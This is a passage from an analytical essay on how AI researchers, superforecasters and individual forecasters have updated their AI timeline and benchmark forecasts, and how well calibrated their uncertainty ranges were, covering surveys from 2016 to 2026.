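An older survey suggests that this ratio has been fairly stable. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. That is an easier standard, and the median dates were earlier: 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. But the 90% date was between six and seven times as far away as the 10% date, as in the 2016 survey.

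The 2023 answers also give a rough estimate of how much respondents disagreed. Among those who gave dates for machine intelligence, the middle 70% of the 50% dates ranged from 7 to 50 years away. If both individual forecasts and the differences between people follow bell curves in the logarithm of the time left, disagreement accounts for slightly more than half of the total variance. The combined forecast has a time-left ratio of about 7, twice that of the typical respondent, so a planner who used it would allow for much more uncertainty than most of the researchers expressed.

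### Questions that change the answer

Changes in question wording can move these forecasts as much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. In 2023, respondents who were asked to give dates for set probabilities put a 50% chance of machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were asked for the same information as probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. By comparison, the forecast wait shortened by less than 40% between 2022 and 2023.

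Respondents asked for dates consistently gave earlier forecasts than those asked for probabilities. In 2016, the median respondent asked for dates gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median probability for the same period was only 30%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same pattern in the 2022 results. It also appears in the questions about specific jobs. In 2023, one version of the question about retail salespeople gave a typical forecast of a 50% chance of automation by 2043, and about 85% of respondents to the other version expected it sooner.

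AI Impacts assigns the versions of the question at random and weights them equally, so this effect can't explain the drop between rounds. Even respondents who got the version that produces longer forecasts gave a shorter timeline in 2023 than the combined 2022 forecast of about 37 years.

The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. In 2023 the 50% date for automating all labour was 69 years later than the one for machine intelligence, a gap more than five times the 13-year change in opinion. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. They suggest several possible causes. Respondents forecast four specific occupations and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated before they forecast all labour, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. They were told to assume that science continues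 without major disruption only in the question about machine intelligence. Some may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or have predicted adoption despite the instructions.

This gap is some of the best evidence in the surveys that individual ranges are too narrow. In 2023, the typical respondent to the first question was 90% sure that machine intelligence would arrive within 50 years, while the typical respondent to the second gave full automation only a 50% chance of arriving within 70 years. If the two questions describe roughly the same event, one group's central estimate is well outside the other group's range. A researcher who knew how much the wording mattered should have given a much wider range in answer to either question.

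Readers mostly see the earlier dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either question. Six gave only the date for machine intelligence, and one gave both.

### The milestones that had already happened

The surveys also include 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and beating the best *Angry Birds* players. Researchers can check many of these forecasts without waiting for human-level AI. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what AI had achieved by early 2023, using three judges to decide the harder cases.

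The 2016 forecasts looked remarkably good. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later, and respondents had correctly expected AI to write good high school history essays in 2023. Only *Angry Birds* fell outside their range. (Alexander calls this a 90% interval, but the survey asks for 10% and 90% dates, so it is an 80% interval, which should miss one outcome in five.)

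Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts separately and also found the overall pace about right. The experts had expected AI to meet 9 milestones by then, and it had met 10. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. It would have worsened to 0.26 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been shorter by the same factor. The experts predicted the number of milestones well, but the modest score suggests they were much worse at predicting which ones AI would meet.

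The 2022 forecasts were far worse. All nine milestones that had been reached came earlier than the median forecast. For eight of them, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. Some had already been reached when respondents answered. The AI program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast was 2027. By 2021, AI had also sorted unfamiliar images into categories and written simple algorithms in Python, but respondents expected both in 2025.

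Alexander considers whether respondents assumed the survey wouldn't include milestones AI had already met, and so read those questions as asking for something harder. But the judges decided that ChatGPT reached five milestones that AI had not yet met at the time of the survey. Respondents had expected these to take between 4 and 10 years, and they took a few months, so this explanation can't account for all of the misses.

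The count of eight misses overstates the evidence, though. One system accounted for five of the milestones, and a respondent who hadn't heard of Pluribus was mistaken about the present, which is a different problem from taking too narrow a view of the future. Alexander's grading is also inconsistent. The 2016 table counts transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model of a scene from a video as met, but the 2022 table counts both as unmet. Grading them consistently would either remove two of the six early successes from the 2016 comparison or add two to the early arrivals in 2022.

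Every miss in 2022 was a milestone that AI met sooner than expected, which was a reason to move the dates earlier. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to meet the milestones and the order in which it did. Moving every date earlier by the same amount would leave the expected order unchanged, so a forecaster who can't tell which milestones are close also needs a wider range for each one.

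Respondents in 2023 shifted their forecasts modestly, moving the 50% date earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Among people who gave dates for set probabilities, the change was statistically significant for seven milestones, all of which moved earlier. Writing a bestseller moved the most, by about six years. The other significant changes included transcribing speech and answering questions with no agreed answer, where language models had visibly improved, but also beating the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot. These results concern medians, so they don't show whether respondents also widened their ranges.

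### Dates that stay the same distance away

Alexander thinks the 2016 respondents may have been lucky. Platt's law is the half-serious observation that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Similarly, people may choose a number that sounds right for how hard a task seems, such as five years for a medium-difficulty task, and give the same answer whenever they are asked. If AI meets the milestone in 2022, people who said "five years" in 2016 look much more perceptive than people who said it in 2022.

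Some milestones fit Platt's law closely. In both 2016 and 2022, respondents expected AI to match a novice at an unfamiliar computer game in about 10 years and to sort very long lists of numbers efficiently in about 5. Across all the milestones, the median date moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved six years under Platt's law, and not at all if forecasters had learned nothing new. The mean moved by only about one year because three dates became much earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, matching top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition by 24, and writing a bestseller by 14.

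The forecasts for machine intelligence fit Platt's law less well. The 50% date stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022, so the wait shortened by about the six years that had passed. The 10% date fits better, since it moved four years later. If people do choose dates this way, they may choose ranges the same way, answering 5, 20 and 50 years because those sound right for a low, even and high chance. Such ranges would be a poor measure of people's uncertainty, and there would be no particular reason to expect a surprise to widen them.

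Properly testing whether researchers widened their uncertainty requires asking the same people more than once, and only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes a small group from the 2016 survey who answered again in late 2019, before GPT-3. The date by which they gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey, but its summary of the 2022 results covers only the main sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) tracks experts' forecasts more directly, with monthly surveys.

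## Survey forecasts around o3 and through the gains of 2026

AI Impacts' survey rounds were more than a year apart, so nobody can tell how much of the change between them came from any one event. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while it was open, on 20 December. About a third of the respondents forecast the coming year before the announcement, and the rest could take o3 into account.

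### Before and after o3

In *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 respondents forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, 17 years earlier than the combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 138 forecasters from before o3's announcement and 275 from after it. The two groups were different people, so any difference between their forecasts could partly reflect who answered early.

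The clearest comparison is on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then reported about 24% for o3, which already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later compared both groups' forecasts with the final result of 40.7%. The median was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. Those figures must be percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been 28%, which is above o3's score. The median therefore rose from roughly 11% to roughly 51%.

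The earlier group expected the record to rise by 1.8 in log-odds over the year. The later group, which had seen o3, started from the new score and expected a rise of 1.2, rather than assuming that more jumps as large as o3's were coming.

Epoch AI calls the later median a slight overreaction, but much of the error may have come from the starting point. The 24% starting score was OpenAI's own measurement, while the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored closer to 18.7%. Adding the later group's expected gain to 18.7% gives 43%, within three points of the result.

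It is harder to tell whether the later group also gave wider ranges, because the published figures for personal intervals combine the two groups. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. For FrontierMath, 132 people gave valid intervals, and 101 of these contained the result, 40.7%. If a third of the intervals (44) came from before o3, at least 13 of those must have contained the result, although that group's median forecast was about 11%. Some people had evidently allowed for a jump they thought unlikely.

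RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning tasks, scored so that 0 matches the AI system's starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. The record rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 during the survey, but Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts were generally higher after the o3 announcement. Respondents apparently took o3's results on other benchmarks as evidence about AI's ability to do research. That was reasonable, since models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. A few respondents went too far and predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximums listed in the survey's background notes.

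### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Epoch AI published the outcomes in early 2026, along with how often the personal 80% intervals contained them.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
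| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so its interval figure may refer to the lower number.)

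The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified was 7 percentage points and the undershoot on OSWorld was 13, but they are almost the same size in log-odds. The Cybench miss is nearly twice as large as either. Respondents who explained their low Cybench forecasts said that the tasks were hard, or that AI companies would avoid publicising high scores on a hacking test.

Several of the errors came from wrong starting figures. The survey gave 35% as the Cybench record because its organizers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. The same expected log-odds gain from 45% would have put the median forecast at 71% and reduced the error by about two-fifths. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from o3's reported 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues explain that this was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The record under the question's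 rules was 62% that December. Some of the respondents who started from 71.7% argued that scores rise quickly at that stage and would end up near 90%.

The revenue baseline was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from that total. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so correcting the baseline still leaves most of the miss. Respondents may also have stayed close to OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which the survey's notes mentioned, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025).

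A forecaster who considers only how fast a number will grow will give too narrow a range if the current number is also uncertain. Current benchmark scores can be very uncertain because laboratories test their own models under different rules from those used by the people who run the benchmark.

Even so, the personal intervals were close to the right width. Across the seven questions, 702 of 906 valid intervals (77%) contained the outcome. On the five benchmarks the share was 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. These results are much better than those of the 2021 Hypermind contest. But intervals were optional, and only 35–39% of the people who answered a question gave a valid one, so these may have been the more careful forecasters. There were also only seven outcomes, so a single one could change the overall share. If Cybench scores had risen as slowly as the median respondent expected,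 the same intervals would have contained the outcome more often.

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning and security researcher, ran a similar exercise that asked readers for 90% intervals. He introduced it in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), where he observed that many people with very confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier. He titled his later review of the answers "AI forecasting retrospective: you're (probably) over-confident". Overconfidence is the usual finding when people state intervals, so the AI Digest result looks like the exception.

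AI Futures Project notes that the AI Digest forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But Epoch AI found that respondents with dates after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those with earlier dates, though the difference was not statistically significant. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't show which group is right about the date, because people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter.

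### Asking the same people again

LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the main problem with the AI Digest comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. For most numerical questions, panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, so the institute can measure each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people.

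Across all questions in the first three waves where the variation in experts' forecasts can be split into personal uncertainty and disagreement between experts, personal uncertainty accounts for 49% and disagreement for 51%, much as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Personal uncertainty's share varies by question. For sales of AI-discovered drugs, it is 41% for the 2030 forecasts and 48% for the 2040 forecasts.

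On one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The typical expert's quartiles were 9% and 28%, while the quartiles of everyone's forecasts pooled into one distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%. Measured in log-odds, the typical expert's interquartile range was 72% as wide as the pooled one.

To see how views changed, the institute asked panelists the same question in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and in the eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question was how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists spread their probability across the levels.

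The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

The average probabilities from all the experts in each wave give a test for widening:

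| Level of impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or below | 37% | 30% |
| 8 | 31% | 35% |
| 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% |

The experts shifted their forecast upwards but kept its width almost the same. The lower levels lost seven points of probability, and slightly more of that went to the middle level than to the top two. If the experts had become less certain, the levels on both sides of the middle should have gained probability. A rough reconstruction, which uses the matched experts' averages and assumes that nobody put any probability below level 6, gives a standard deviation of 1.17 levels in the first wave and 1.13 in the eighth.

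They also agreed more about the most likely outcome. Among matched experts, the share who gave level 8 the highest probability rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest. While 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level, so the average squared change was at least 0.26. Under Augenblick and Rabin's rule, each person's variance should have fallen by about that much on average. If personal uncertainty makes up half of the total variance on this question too, it started at around 0.7, and more than a third of it should have disappeared in nine months, even though the question is about 2040. But the total variance fell by less than 0.1. Growing disagreement is unlikely to have hidden a larger fall in personal uncertainty,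 since the panelists' favourite levels moved closer together.

The panelists had all lived through the same nine months of AI news and still moved in opposite directions. This fits better with many of them placing AI on this scale inconsistently than with their first answers being too narrow. A level such as "technology of the century" is open to interpretation, so LEAP's questions about measurable quantities should be a better test of widening once enough of them have been repeated.

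### A date for AGI

The eighth wave also asked about AGI. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's forecast for the year has a median of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

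The LEAP forecast's time-left ratio is about 3, compared with about 6 for the Metaculus crowd's forecast of general AI two months later. Part of the gap exists because the Metaculus figure includes disagreement among forecasters. The LEAP quartiles also leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Restoring that 20% and interpolating linearly between the published quartiles moves the median from 2050 to about 2057 and the 75th percentile to well after 2065. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median therefore makes the forecast seem earlier and narrower than it was.

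The institute hadn't asked this question before, so its survey can't show whether the experts widened their ranges. However, their median is about 20 years later than the Metaculus crowd's, and their interquartile range begins after the crowd's ends. The two groups use different definitions, but neither allowed much for the possibility that the other is right.

### Votes instead of probabilities

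One of LEAP's best-known results was harder to interpret than it first appeared. The first wave described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

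The survey actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a scenario's expected share of votes is not the same as its probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share is then 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), well above the 23% chance she gives rapid progress.

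The vote share also doesn't show how certain she is. Someone who is sure that the panel will split, with 30% voting for "rapid", should answer 30%. So should someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will vote for it and a 70% chance that nobody will. The first person is confident that the world will be ambiguous and the second is very unsure what kind of world to expect, but a test for widening couldn't distinguish them because they give the same answer.

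Nobody knows how many panelists noticed the distinction. The full question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Readers' interpretation of the original 23% was roughly right if most panelists simply gave their probability of rapid progress, but not if they answered the question as written.

The institute corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast about "rapid progress" without some way of deciding whether it happened, and that a vote by the panel provides one. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the problem had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepts much of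 this and notes that the error concerns only one of 18 questions, but would ask people directly for their own probability and add a question about the panel that the institute can score.

The AGI question in the eighth wave comes closer to that proposal because panelists answer it with a probability. But this is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so it combines a belief about AI with a belief about how other panelists will judge it.

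### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

LEAP's forecasts of measurable progress have often gone out of date quickly. In the fourth wave, held in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

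A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one. With so few problems, a model with a 20% chance of solving each would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in its score. The question also counts the best result by any model, so luck can only raise the record. Forecasters who knew this had good reason to raise the upper end of their forecasts, whatever they thought about the pace of AI progress.

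The same thing happened during the eighth wave. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long human experts need for the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had come within three weeks of the survey opening.

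By the autumn there were enough results for a broader comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including some he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

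The starkest underestimate was on FrontierMath. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The score reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, though more bullish than most, had predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

Widening the interval alone would have been a poor way to correct a miss this large. A forecaster with a median of 32% and a distribution symmetrical in log-odds would have needed a 90% interval from 1.4% to 94% just to include 94%. Values below 19% were already ruled out, because the record was 19% when LEAP first asked and records don't fall. The forecaster would have needed a higher median, a much longer upper tail, or both.

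AI advanced even faster in mathematical research than on the benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the second wave of LEAP, which 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had estimated a 7% chance of this by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

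Experts disagreed widely about this question, and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030. A reader who saw only the median would have thought an early solution much less plausible than a reader who saw the whole range of answers would.

Revenue forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. However, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Together with the AI Digest respondents' overestimate of public concern, this suggests that forecasters have mainly underestimated what AI systems can do and what people will pay for them.

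The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He doesn't state the intervals' confidence level. If they were the interquartile ranges that LEAP collects, three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would get. If they were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about 8% of the time.

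Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. When his median was halfway between the two trends, his range needed to be wide enough to include both.

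By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. Both corrections mainly raise the median. He forecast that METR's measure would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, nearly twice the median expert's forecast, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours. That range is narrow for a record that doubled while LEAP's survey was open.

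## Individual forecasters who published their timelines more than once

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, but it only began in 2025. A few individuals have been publishing forecasts under their own names for much longer. If one person's distribution widens, that person has become less certain, whereas a group's distribution can also widen because its members disagree more.

A forecaster's earlier and later timelines can be compared only if the milestone stays the same, and these forecasters use several. Ajeya Cotra, who began as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project use "AGI" for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost any kind of mental work. They also forecast an automated coder, meaning AI so good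 at writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, forecasts the full automation of AI research.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Early point | Median | Late point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036 | 2050 | 60% by 2064 |
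| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030 | 2040 | 60% by 2050 |
| Lifland | 2021 | Transformative AI | 10% by 2036 | 2060 | 67% by 2100 |
| Lifland | Jul 2022 | Transformative AI | 20% by 2036 | 2050 | – |
| Samotsvety | Sep 2022 | AGI, defined by economic impact | 32% by 2042 | – | 73% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety | Jan 2023 | AGI, defined by a Turing test | 31% by 2030 | 2041 | 81% by 2100 |
| Greenblatt | Start of 2025 | Automated AI research | 25% by Jul 2028 | Jan 2032 | – |
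| Greenblatt | Later in 2025 | Automated AI research | 25% by Jul 2030 | Jan 2034 | – |
| Lifland | Dec 2025 | Automated coder | 10% by mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 90% by 2085 |
| Kokotajlo | Dec 2025 | AGI | 9% by end of 2026 | Dec 2030 | 94% by 2050 |

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. As Epoch AI explains, she started with how much computation this would take using 2020 methods. She treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Her estimates ranged from about 10^28 arithmetic operations, based on what one brain does from birth to age 32, to about 10^41, based on what every nervous system has done since the first neurons evolved. Four other "biological anchors" fall between these two, and she gave 65% of the weight to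 three of them, which assume an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain. She kept 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, computing prices would fall and spending would grow, which gave her the chance that someone could afford enough computation by each year.

Two years later, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance. First, she had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, because progress on everything else would quickly follow. Second, she decided that such a system might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which would make it cheaper to train. Her sixth reason was that benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected,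 though she wasn't sure how much weight this deserved. Her seventh was that her estimate of computing prices had been nearly ten times too high.

Most of the ten-year shift in Cotra's forecast came from rethinking what a transformative system would have to do. Because she used the same name for a milestone she now understood differently, her earlier and later forecasts aren't quite comparable, even though the change between them is unusually well documented.

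Cotra said her forecast had become concentrated in a narrower band of years. Her probability rose from 10% to 60% over 32 years in her 2020 forecast and over 24 years in her 2022 forecast. Relative to the time left, though, the band had widened. Her 60% date was 2.75 times as far away as her 15% date in 2020 and 3.5 times as far in 2022. If she had kept both dates the same, the ratio would have risen to only 3.0. The increase is larger when measured from her 10% date, but in 2022 she put that date at 2026, only four years away. Readers found it odd that she gave 10% to the period up to 2026 and only 5% to the next four years.

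Readers also questioned the late end of Cotra's forecast. Her numbers implied that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, it had only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. Cotra replied that companies couldn't keep increasing their spending so quickly forever. One reader agreed but pointed out that a drop in probability at 2040 makes sense only if the forecaster knows the slowdown will start around then. A forecaster who is unsure should spread the drop over many years.

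Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds a similar problem in the original model. Cotra's anchors covered 13 orders of magnitude, which allowed for great uncertainty about how much computation AI would need. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that she had used single values for how fast algorithms improve and prices fall, and concluded that the model was probably overconfident. Algorithms were the main source of error. Cotra had assumed they would get about 30% more efficient each year, based mostly on one paper about image recognition, and had said she'd researched this part of the model least. In later data, the figure was about 200%.

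Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold the model implied. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so a system that needs 10^35 requires 12 orders of magnitude more. That increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. If Cotra had put a range on the growth rate, her model would have given much more probability to early dates. It gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as soon as many forecasters now expect.

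### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra has since made shorter-term forecasts, and in January 2026 she scored her predictions for the previous year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated every benchmark score except FrontierMath's and underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The 80th percentile is 2.7 times the median and the 20th is a little over half of it, so she left more room for revenue to exceed her median, as it had the year before. She hadn't published a range for the previous year, so it is impossible to say whether this one was wider.

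Her range for software tasks was tighter. At the time, the best AI system had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert about 4.8 hours. She expected that length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March she considered this forecast clearly too conservative.

She also listed five tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by 13 August AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, she thought it had done one in spirit, by finding mathematical results good enough for a top journal, though it might not be able to write the paper. It was still far from being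 able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra estimates that AI reached these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities were more accurate than that figure suggests, since they implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and it had completed roughly four with more than four months left. She didn't think the faster pace should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the 10% she had given to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI.

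### Lifland and Samotsvety in 2022 and 2023

Lifland gave one of the few explicit responses to the missed MATH and MMLU forecasts. According to AI Futures Project, which has collected his past medians, he cited those misses in July 2022 when he moved his median from about 2060 to about 2050. He also raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 10% to 20%. If the logarithm of the time left follows a bell curve, the early half of his forecast, the side where AI had surprised him, was about as wide as before. He described the late tail as still fat but gave no number for it.

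His median then fell 12 years to 2038 by January 2024, the largest drop in his record. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during that period, but he no longer remembers exactly what caused the change. His best guess is that he was responding to faster progress than he had expected, including GPT-4, and perhaps to Cotra's update.

The Samotsvety group, to which Lifland belongs, published one forecast before ChatGPT's release and one after. In September 2022, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). Four months later, it gave 31% by 2030 and 81% by 2100. The time within which it saw roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI had shrunk from 20 years to seven, while its chance of no AGI this century had fallen only from 27% to 19%. If the time left follows a bell curve on a log scale, the time-left ratio rose from roughly 5 to roughly 10.

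Samotsvety's second forecast looks like the clearest widening after a surprise in any of these records, but the definition also changed. The first forecast was for AI that transforms the economy as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, while the second was for AI that passes a demanding Turing test, which might happen years earlier. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* calls the new probabilities a bit higher than the old ones but doesn't mention the change in definition. It attributes the difference to more time to think, experience with the latest AI systems, and a move away from methods that rely on general rates of technological progress.

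The January forecast also includes each person's 10%, 50% and 90% dates, which is unusual. Six of the eight forecasters gave a 90% date, and the other two thought there was at least a 10% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving. For the typical forecaster who gave a 90% date, it was about six times as far away as their 50% date, compared with 2.5 times for the typical AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. By a rough calculation, most of the group's total variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement between forecasters accounts for less than a tenth, compared with about half in the survey.

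*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* gives the group's average median as 2041, with a "50% CI" of 2035 to 2047 that measures only how far apart the eight forecasters' medians were. The same method gives a 95% interval starting in 2008 for the group's 90% date, the date by which it puts the chance of AGI at 90%. In a comment on the post, another analyst fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. This moved the median only slightly, to 2043, but moved the 90% date from 2164 to 2104.

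### Kokotajlo's dates and the change of model

Kokotajlo's recorded median was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 that November, six months after GPT-3. The first two are loose estimates based on the probabilities he gave for 2040. The third was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so his median for AGI may have fallen by less than 20 years in 2020.

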